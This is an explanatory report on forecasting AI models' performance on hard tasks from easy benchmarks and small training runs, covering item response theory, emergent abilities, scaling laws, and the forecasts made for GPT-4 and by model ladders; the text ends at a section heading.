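# Can AI performance on easy tasks forecast performance on hard tasks?

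## What it means to forecast hard tasks from easy ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to record and compare what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. Developers, forecasters and safety testers also use benchmark results to predict how a model, or its successor, will do on tasks that they cannot set today.

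Researchers use easier measurements to forecast performance on hard tasks when testing those tasks directly would be too expensive, dangerous or uninformative. The research organisation METR (2026) gives the example of a new method for training the largest models, whose benefits may not show until someone has spent millions of dollars on computing. Researchers therefore try such methods on small models first. Other tests are dangerous, such as letting a model try to break into a hospital's network. Many of the tasks that people care about most are also beyond every current model, so a direct test would give only scores of zero, which don't show how far the models are from succeeding. In this report, the "easy measure" is the test or small model that supplies the results, and the "hard target" is the performance that researchers want to forecast.

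### Three inferences

Three different inferences go by the name of forecasting here, and people often cite evidence for one in support of another.

One kind of forecast uses small models' scores on a task to predict a large model's score on the same task. A developer trains a series of small models, plots their scores against their size, and extends the curve to a model a thousand times larger, assuming the curve keeps its shape.

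Another kind of forecast goes from easy tasks to hard ones for the same model. For example, someone sees a model solve nearly all the school mathematics problems in a test and concludes that it will solve a fair share of university problems. This assumes that the university problems require only more of the same abilities that the school problems required.

Test results can fail to predict performance on real work even when the tasks are equally hard, because the standard of success differs. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, an automatically scored benchmark of real software bugs. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after adjusting for their own inconsistency, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes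 that the projects had accepted. Because the agents had only one attempt each and no feedback, METR does not conclude that they were incapable of doing better.

Real forecasts often combine these inferences. A laboratory that scores a small model on short coding exercises, then predicts how much a larger future model will help its own researchers, has made all three at once. If the forecast fails, the failure alone does not show which inference was wrong.

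### What makes a task hard

A task's difficulty depends on who or what attempts it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person without paper but easy for a calculator. Every measure of difficulty is therefore relative to some solver, and researchers use at least four such measures.

Human completion time is how long a competent person needs to finish a task. Human ratings include school grade levels, experts' labels of easy, medium and hard, and exam error rates. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) takes its error rates from a decade of South Korea's national university entrance exam in mathematics. Model failure rates are the share of models, or of attempts, that get a task wrong. Cost is the money spent on a solution. METR's cost measure, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement on a problem. For a contest to train a small language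 model as fast as possible, METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

These measures rank tasks differently. Copying out a long table may take a person an hour but be easy, while a riddle that takes a minute may defeat most people. Tasks that are hard for people may also be easy for models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of elementary question. Model failure rates bear most directly on what models will do, but nobody can estimate them well for a task until some models have solved it. Human time and ratings are available beforehand, but they may put the tasks in the wrong order.

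### The Rasch model

The simplest way to turn an easy score into a hard forecast comes from educational testing. In 1960 the Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed a model in which a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Statisticians call this kind of model an item response model, where an item is a single question. When ability equals difficulty, P, the chance of success, is 50%. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (P divided by the chance of failure) by e, about 2.7. Neither ability nor difficulty has a natural zero, so only differences between values are meaningful. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to AI by treating thousands of language models as the students.

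Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of easy items correctly. Its odds of a correct answer are 95 to 5, or 19, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so its ability is 2.94 units above the difficulty of those items. On items four units harder, its ability is 1.06 units below their difficulty, and the formula gives a forecast accuracy of 26%. A model that answers 99% of the easy items correctly has odds of 99, so its ability is 4.60 units above their difficulty. Its ability is still 0.60 units above the difficulty of the harder items, and its forecast accuracy on them is 64%.

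| Score on easy items | Ability above easy items, in units | Forecast on items four units harder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 2% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 7% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 14% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 26% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 64% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 95% |

On an easy test of 100 questions, the models that score 95% and 99% differ by four right answers, which chance alone could produce. The standard error of a score s on n independent questions is √(s(1−s)/n), or 2.2 percentage points for the 95% model and 1.0 for the 99% model. The four-point gap is less than twice its standard error of 2.4. If a single model gets 95 of 100 right, its true success rate could plausibly lie between 89% and 98%, so the forecast for the harder items runs from 13% to 45%. Even if the easy test is otherwise sound, it is too easy or too short to support the forecast.

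### Floor, ceiling and saturation

The trouble arises because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A four-point gain from 50% to 54% corresponds to a 0.16-unit increase in ability, while one from 95% to 99% corresponds to 1.65 units, about ten times as much. The flat stretch near a perfect score is the ceiling. The highest achievable score may be below 100%, because some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys.

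The flat stretch near zero is the floor. If one model's ability is eight units below a test's difficulty and another's is six units below, both will most likely score zero on 100 questions. The same two-unit gap would produce scores of 50% and 88% on a test whose difficulty matched the weaker model's ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from both ends of the scale. OpenAI's first GPT model and its much better successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's far later models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

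On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score expected from guessing. Item response models account for this with a guessing rate c, so that P = c + (1 − c) × the original formula. With four options, c is 25%, so a score of 30% corresponds to real success on only about 7% of the questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits a version that also gives each question its own slope.

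A test is saturated when the best models all reach its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation: the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the highest score anyone has observed. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in its sample were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often. A forecaster who relies on an established easy measure with a long record of past scores is therefore likely to be using it in the range where scores change least as models improve.

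### One scale for every task and every model

The forecasts of 26% and 64% assumed that the harder items were four units harder. In practice, researchers have to estimate that distance from the results of models that have attempted both sets. Ho and colleagues did this for whole benchmarks, placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the data came from models scoring near the minimum. This weakness matters because the newest and hardest tests are the ones people most want to forecast.

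The forecasts also depend on the exact shape of the curve. An S-curve built from the normal distribution has thinner tails than Rasch's but fits the middle of the data about as well, so it is hard to tell from that data which curve is right. Converting the four-unit gap to the thinner-tailed curve leaves the first model's forecast nearly unchanged, at 24%, but cuts the second model's from 64% to 49%.

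The most important assumption, though, is that a single scale of difficulty holds for all tasks and all models. Under the Rasch model, a more able model has a better chance on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, point out that this remains true even if each item gets its own slope. Real models break this rule. Luo and colleagues compared two variants of the same 70-billion-parameter model, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on 5,761 reasoning questions. Their totals differed by seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in the right order and Smaug was better at logical deduction, a pattern that a single ability score for each model cannot reproduce.

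Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, though to varying degrees. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that one underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance shared by twelve benchmarks. Zhu then tried to predict models' scores on each benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. Three factors predicted better than one under linear methods, which fitted best, but under tree-based methods one factor did better on the benchmarks of paid work, Zhu's main interest. Some pairs of tests are barely correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge. That figure probably understates the relationship, because HumanEval is an old test on which strong models all score near the maximum, which weakens any correlation.

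Ho and colleagues use a single number to represent a model's abilities, though they concede that no single number can capture them. It still works rather well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of software task that models can complete. But they pool the number from many benchmarks, which lets the quirks of individual tests cancel out. A forecast from one easy measure to one hard target lacks this advantage.

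### Loss, scaling laws and metrics

Forecasts from small models to large ones often use another kind of easy measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so lower is better. If a model gives every correct piece a probability of one in four, its loss is ln 4, or 1.39. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) uses an equivalent measure, perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 in this example.

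Unlike test scores, loss is informative even for very small models. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. However, it does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward to solve science problems and write code. Loss alone also does not show whether a model will succeed at a given task. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, but these rates do not show which problems the newer models will solve.

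A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's size, training data or computing power to its loss or test score. In a common form, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the reducible loss, the part that training can still remove, by the same fraction. If the reducible loss falls from 1.00 to 0.80 and then to 0.64 over two such increases, the curve predicts 0.51 after the next.

Whether a test score is all-or-nothing or continuous affects what a forecaster can see. An all-or-nothing metric gives credit only when the whole answer is right. The usual example is exact match, which compares the model's answer with the correct one character by character. A continuous metric, such as the probability that the model puts on the right answer, gives partial credit. METR favours continuous scores for measuring improvement because they reveal differences between models with fewer observations.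 *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, uses both types. It counts the parts of a task that an AI agent does better than a human reference solution, and it also records the margin, which shows how close a failed attempt came.

All-or-nothing scoring can also turn small differences into large ones. Kelly and colleagues gave models four versions of each elementary question, drew four attempts at each version, and counted a success only if all sixteen attempts were right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and 29.4 points under the stricter rule. All-or-nothing scoring can also hide improvement among small models, since exact match may stay at zero across a series of them while the probability of the right answer rises steadily from one to the next.

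## Multi-digit arithmetic and the dispute over sudden abilities

Three-digit addition is the best-known case in which small models' scores gave no sign of what a larger model could do. In 2020 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. The easy measure in this case was the small versions' score, and the hard target was the largest version's score on the same sums. A forecaster who extended the flat part of the curve would have predicted a score near zero for the largest version, about 80 percentage points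 too low.

### Abilities that small models seemed to lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. That conclusion holds if the small models cannot do the task at all, but it may not hold if they are slowly improving and the test is too coarse to show it. Much of the later dispute is about which is true.

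Their plots put the computation used in training on the horizontal axis, where each step multiplies it by ten, and the test score on the vertical axis. The typical curve runs along the floor for several steps and then climbs. These are some of the points at which they saw it climb:

| Task | First model above the floor | Parameters | Training computation, in arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
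| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows that a chance-level score can be a very poor guide to how later models will do. GPT-3's developers found that their largest model did no better than guessing on this task, and suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM kept the same general design, used about eight times as much computation, and beat chance. In 2022, every model still failed dozens of the tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Wei and colleagues thought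 new abilities were most likely to appear on those tasks. Ganguli and colleagues saw a safety problem, because if harmful abilities arrive in the same way, testing smaller models won't reveal them in advance.

The size at which models begin to score above near zero on the same task can differ between model families. On a mixed arithmetic test, GPT-3 reached that point at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which introduced an open model with 20 billion parameters, reports scores for three-digit addition without worked examples in the prompt. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, got 8.8% right, while the three smaller GPT-3 versions in the comparison got 0.3% or less. The largest GPT-3 got 34%, compared with 80% when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-NeoX scored only slightly higher than GPT-J on three-digit addition, at 9.9%,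 but much higher on subtraction, at 34.4% compared with 4.6%.

### How a steady gain can look like a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produces many of these jumps. They start from the scaling law for loss and suppose that the loss on each digit of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting a digit right equals e^−loss, so p rises smoothly towards 1. Exact match requires every digit to be right. If each of the L digits is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L.

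For a five-digit answer, the two ways of scoring the same models come out as follows:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Loss per digit | Expected wrong digits out of five | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

The first two steps in the table each raise per-digit accuracy, p, by 0.30, but the first adds 3 points to the exact-match score and the second adds 30. The last step raises p by half as much and adds another 45 points. The number of wrong digits falls in proportion to the gain in p throughout, so the models themselves never change suddenly.

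Two features of ordinary testing make the effect worse. A model in the top row gets one answer in 3,125 right, so it will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 97% of the time. Researchers also had few models to plot. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI's public service offered four sizes of GPT-3. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so even a gradual rise between the two would appear as a single leap.

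The formula can also be used to estimate per-digit accuracy from the exact-match scores on three-digit sums. If the answers had three digits and the errors were independent, an exact-match score of 1% would imply that a model got about 22% of digits right, 8% would imply 43%, and 80% would imply 93%. Per-digit accuracy would therefore rise much more gradually than the exact-match score, but it would still at least double between the version with 2.7 billion parameters (the largest below 6 billion) and the one with 13 billion.

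### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first had the four available versions of GPT-3 multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they counted only exact matches as correct, scores for answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model size. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. By this measure, performance improved steadily with model size.

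Edit distance is a generous measure, since a model can get the length and first digit of a sum right by rough estimation. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment on the same tasks, which kept the exact-match rule but used many more test questions. Every version of GPT-3, including the one with 350 million parameters, scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. The small models could answer some sums correctly, but too rarely for earlier tests with fewer questions to detect.

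In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench for jumps automatically, by dividing each curve's total range by the size of its typical step. A score that rises by 33 points in four equal steps gets a value of 4, while one that rises by 1, 1, 1 and then 30 points gets 33. At most five of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model puts the highest probability on the right option and none otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

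The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it needs to be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. If researchers mostly use exact match and multiple-choice grade, most jumps will appear under those metrics whatever their cause. The LaMDA comparison is stronger evidence because it holds the tasks and models fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some jumps may be due to chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, there are some 88,000 curves, and a few will look abrupt through noise alone.

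For the third test, the researchers tried to produce sudden jumps in the performance of image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply at a certain size. Networks that read handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly. This shows that a metric can create the appearance of emergence, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

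Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2022, when they warned that exact match may hide small accumulating gains. On the six emergent BIG-Bench tasks they tested, the loss improved even among models whose scores were still near chance. They also tried metrics that give partial credit on three tasks with written answers. The jumps remained, which they took as evidence that exact match did not fully explain them. But some of those metrics can also change abruptly. BLEU compares sequences of up to four words with a reference text, and it gives a perfect three-word answer a score of zero because the answer contains no four-word sequence. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, drop sharply when the error rate per token (a word or piece of a word) rises slightly, from 0.05 to 0.10.

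By 2023, both sides accepted that small models often improve in ways the usual score doesn't detect, but they disagreed about how much this helps forecasters.

### What a smoother score leaves unsolved

Schaeffer and colleagues say in the paper that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer went further and suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. The experiments don't support that stronger claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, accepts that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, since others remain under continuous metrics.

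The independence assumption is one weak point, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit. *PotARCin* (2026) tests it outside arithmetic, using puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. It sets five tasks about each rule, such as defining it and inverting it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on a low-effort setting, completed all five for 46.6% of the puzzles, whereas multiplying its five separate success rates gives 34.0%. On a harder set it completed all five in 6.0% of cases, against a product of 0.3%. Successes cluster, presumably because a model that has understood a rule can use it in several ways. The harder set had only 100 trials, but even the low end of the margin of error, 2.8%, is about nine times the product. A forecast built on p^L may therefore be too low, and proportionally furthest off when success rates are near zero, which is where an early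 warning would be most useful.

A different objection is that people often need the whole answer to be right. Wei's reply to the critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, uses the example of 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but it is no more useful to someone who wants the sum. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain within a short period. Both descriptions are accurate, but if the hurdle represents a dangerous ability, a safety tester has to know when the model will acquire it.

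Researchers could still answer that question with the gradual measure if it allowed forecasts. This looks feasible for addition, because everyone knows beforehand that the answer consists of digits and that all of them must be right. Even so, converting accuracy per digit into accuracy on whole answers magnifies forecasting errors. A forecaster who expects 90% accuracy per digit will predict 59% accuracy on five-digit answers, but if the model gets 95% of digits right, the result will be 77%. For most other tasks, nobody knows the parts beforehand. Writing a working program or a correct proof also requires getting many things right, but according to Windows on Theory, researchers often cannot split such a task into simpler, predictable components before a model has solved it.

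Schaeffer and colleagues drew all their smooth curves for language models using models that already existed, and they already had the large model's answers when they chose edit distance or the Brier score. Wei objected that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores from a smoother metric, and recalled that his own group had been unable to do so from its loss curves. The experiment he described to settle the matter would use small models to forecast a large model's loss, then convert that loss into an exact-match score.

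### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) attempted a forecast of this kind in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They kept exact match instead of switching to a softer metric, because the strict score was the one they cared about, and measured it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a question until one or two answers pass, then divides passes by attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 0.005%. They stopped after about 100,000 failed attempts, so the method can detect success rates of around one in 100,000, far below what an ordinary test would show.

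To extrapolate these rates they used nearly the same formula as Schaeffer and colleagues. If the loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power of the number of parameters N, the success rate P on the whole answer follows

P = e^(−c × N^−α)

where c and α are constants that the researchers estimate from small models. The logarithm of −ln P then forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of N. Suppose that a small model succeeds 0.1% of the time and one ten times larger succeeds 1% of the time. The value of −ln P has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. The formula predicts another fall of a third with each further tenfold increase, which gives success rates of 4.6% and then 13%.

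Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion. The tasks were HumanEval (a set of short programming problems) and two BIG-Bench tests, one of reasoning about dates and one of guessing a film from a string of emojis. They made each forecast in two ways, first by fitting a single curve to the average score on the test, and then by fitting a curve to each question and adding up the results. For questions that the small models almost never solved, the second method also used the loss on the correct answer.

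| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Error | Forecast question by question | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.990% | 6.550% | +9% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% | +21% | 4.402% | +3% |
| Dates, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9% | 0.352% | +2% |
| Films from emojis, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | −9% | 0.311% | +19% |

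The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues report in their abstract is the smallest of the four, probably partly by luck. The others are still good forecasts of quantities that a normal test would hardly detect. The emoji task is the most interesting because Wei and colleagues had classed it as emergent, with no sign of success in any model before PaLM. Using PassUntil, Hu and colleagues measured a success rate in models with a tiny fraction of PaLM's parameters.

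However, the forecasts covered only a small increase in model size. The target model was 1.6 times as large as the largest model used for the fit, whereas the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic that surprised people came between two models that differed 13-fold in size. The target model also succeeded at most 6% of the time on every task, so Hu and colleagues never tested whether the formula holds where success rates rise steeply. PassUntil needs an automatic check on each answer, and it does not yet work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses far outnumber a small model's real successes.

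Some tasks did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues applied PassUntil to eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as dates written in an odd format. On five of them, the success rate grew faster than the formula allows, and the growth sped up as models got larger. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the limit on attempts, which left too few data points to judge. Wei and colleagues had listed this group of tasks among those that improve smoothly, so the success rate can accelerate even when the ordinary score rises smoothly. Acceleration is dangerous for forecasters because a curve fitted to early models will underestimate how well later ones perform.

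Hu and colleagues proved that the number of steps in a task cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows their formula. The easy steps improve first, and then the hardest step limits performance on the whole task, so growth slows relative to the formula. They propose that a large model may contain several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a mechanism which improves quickly with size overtakes one that was better in small models. A curve with two such mechanisms fitted their data more closely than the original formula did, but it has twice as many adjustable constants, and they drew it after seeing the results. Direct evidence from inside the models is still scarce. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) count 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued as emergent, and report that researchers have begun to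 find internal mechanisms for only a handful.

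## Forecasting large models from small training runs: GPT-4 and after

In March 2023, seven months before Hu and colleagues published their repeated-sampling method, OpenAI reported a forecast that used nearly the same formula over a far larger increase in scale. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted the coding ability of GPT-4, then its strongest language model, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI registered the predictions before training ended, using only information it had before training began. This was a stricter test than the after-the-fact curves of Schaeffer and colleagues.

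### The forecast of GPT-4's coding score

The test was HumanEval, which has 164 problems. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) on each problem, averaged the logarithms over a group of problems, and fitted a power law:

−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^−k

Here C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models. Suppose that the left-hand side falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in C and is 2.05 for a model trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, which means a typical pass rate of e^−2.05, or 13%. Three more tenfold increases bring the value down to 1.05, so the forecast for the large model is 35%. If the value actually falls by a quarter at each step, the large model will reach 42%. A small error in the slope therefore changes the forecast only modestly, even over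 a thousandfold extrapolation.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. The published graph covers the third-easiest bucket, where GPT-4 landed very close to the curve. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other buckets were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The report gives no error figures and doesn't explain the miss. It may have happened because the formula has no term for failures that remain at any scale, and so implies that pass rates approach 100%. A few badly worded problems could then make the forecast too high for a bucket in which the model solves nearly everything else. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pretraining loss does include such a term, and it forecast that loss accurately from models with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

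OpenAI excluded the 15 problems because at least one model in the fit never solved them in a large number of attempts. That model's measured pass rate was therefore zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI hypothesised that the power law holds for all the problems, but the forecast could not test this on the excluded ones. They make up 9% of HumanEval, so even a perfect forecast for the other 149 would leave the overall score, which turned out to be 67%, uncertain by up to nine points.

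The exclusion matters more for forecasting hard tasks in general. The "hard" problems in this forecast were ones that models with a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power could already sometimes solve. An ability that small models never show, the case that worried Ganguli and colleagues, would have been excluded. In OpenAI's tests on problems from Leetcode, a site for programming practice, GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, solved 12 of 41 easy problems and none of 45 hard ones, while GPT-4 solved 31 easy problems and 3 hard ones. A forecaster can't use GPT-3.5's zero in the formula, and the models in OpenAI's fit were presumably much weaker than GPT-3.5. OpenAI warned that some abilities remain hard to predict, such as performance on hindsight neglect, a task on which GPT-4 reversed a downward trend.

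### Why averages are easier to forecast than single tasks

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), posted on the forum LessWrong a year before GPT-4, was much more pessimistic about forecasting. It tested whether the tasks that improved quickly between a small model and the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Gopher also improved quickly between that version and the 280-billion-parameter one. The correlation between the two gains was about zero. It was also about zero on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and for the step from Gopher to DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM, the earlier gain accounted for 4% of the variation in the later one.

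Noise may explain much of this. The middle model's score is added when calculating the earlier gain and subtracted when calculating the later one. If the middle model is lucky on a task, the earlier gain looks too large and the later one too small, which lowers the correlation. Suppose that each task has its own true rate of improvement, the same at both steps, and that these rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of s. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of σ, the covariance of the two gains is s² − σ². On a task with 100 questions, σ is about 5 points for a model that gets half of them right, so if s were also 5 points, the correlation would be zero. The post discusses this kind of cancellation but calls it unlikely to happen every time.

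Commenters also raised an objection that doesn't depend on noise. If scores follow an S-curve, a task that has just improved quickly may be close to its ceiling, and one that has hardly moved may be about to improve quickly. The latest gain is then a poor predictor even when every curve is regular. Rescaling the scores as log-odds, which should straighten such curves, left the correlation at zero. But many of the smaller models were guessing on MMLU, and no rescaling can recover information from guesses. The analysis shows that one recent gain on one task is a bad basis for a forecast, but not that a curve through many models would fail too.

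Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, fitted such curves in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). It used 36 model sizes from 11 model designs, spanning a 100,000-fold range of computing power. It estimated each model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, then fitted an S-curve from loss to test score. To check the method, it set aside the results of the strongest models and forecast them from the rest. For average scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench, the forecasts were off by 6 points on average over a tenfold increase in computing power. Forecasts for more than half of the individual tasks were within 10%, but some errors were much larger, especially on multiple-choice tasks.

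Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel and sudden jumps at different scales add up to a gradual rise. But a forecaster who predicts the average correctly still doesn't know which tasks the next model will learn. The method also requires models that already score above the floor, because forecasters can't tell from low scores alone when the steep part of the curve will begin.

### Model ladders

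Epoch AI used the loss on ordinary text as its intermediate step. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead used a loss on the task itself to forecast individual tests. This task loss depends on the probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer.

They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on four different amounts of text. The targets were two much larger models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. The whole ladder cost less than 1% of the computing power that went into the targets. For each test, the forecast has two steps:

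1. A power law, L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, gives the task loss L from the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D. E is the part of the loss that remains however large N and D become.
2. An S-curve gives the accuracy from the task loss. To fit it, the researchers used about 1,400 snapshots of the small models, saved during training.

The larger target used about 200 times as much computing power as the largest model on the ladder. These are the forecasts for it:

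| Test | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.3% | 51.6% | −0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 82.1% | 83.0% | −0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9% | 61.6% | −1.7 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings of short passages) | 85.3% | 83.2% | +2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 77.6% | 74.1% | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | 44.9% | 48.6% | −3.7 |
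| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2% | 87.2% | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.7% | 63.8% | −11.1 |

The two science tests with the worst forecasts differ greatly in difficulty, so difficulty alone does not explain the misses. On ARC-Challenge, the power law put the task loss 9.4% too high, and the S-curve then gave too low an accuracy even for the true loss, so the errors compounded. On CommonsenseQA, the loss forecast was off by 18.5%, but the S-curve for that test is gentle, and the final error was only 3.5 points. Forecasters have to choose an intermediate step before seeing the result, and the better choice varies by test. Using ordinary text loss instead of task loss would have cut the relative error on ARC-Challenge from 17.5% to 3.9% but raised it on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0%.

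Bhagia and colleagues looked for a warning sign of bad forecasts. They measured how much the task loss of the largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten snapshots and compared this with the error of the S-curve step for the 7-billion-parameter target. Across ten tests the correlation was 0.82. However, one test, WinoGrande, had both the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Without it the correlation falls to about 0.33, so fluctuation is a weak warning sign.

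The researchers left WinoGrande and another test, BoolQ, out of the main results because the ladder models did not improve steadily on them. They also scored each question by which answer text the model gave the highest probability, instead of listing the options and asking for a letter. Asking for a letter better reflects what large models can do, but every ladder model did no better than guessing in that format. As with OpenAI's 15 problems, the forecasts cover only the tasks on which small models already gave a usable signal.

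### Using other people's models

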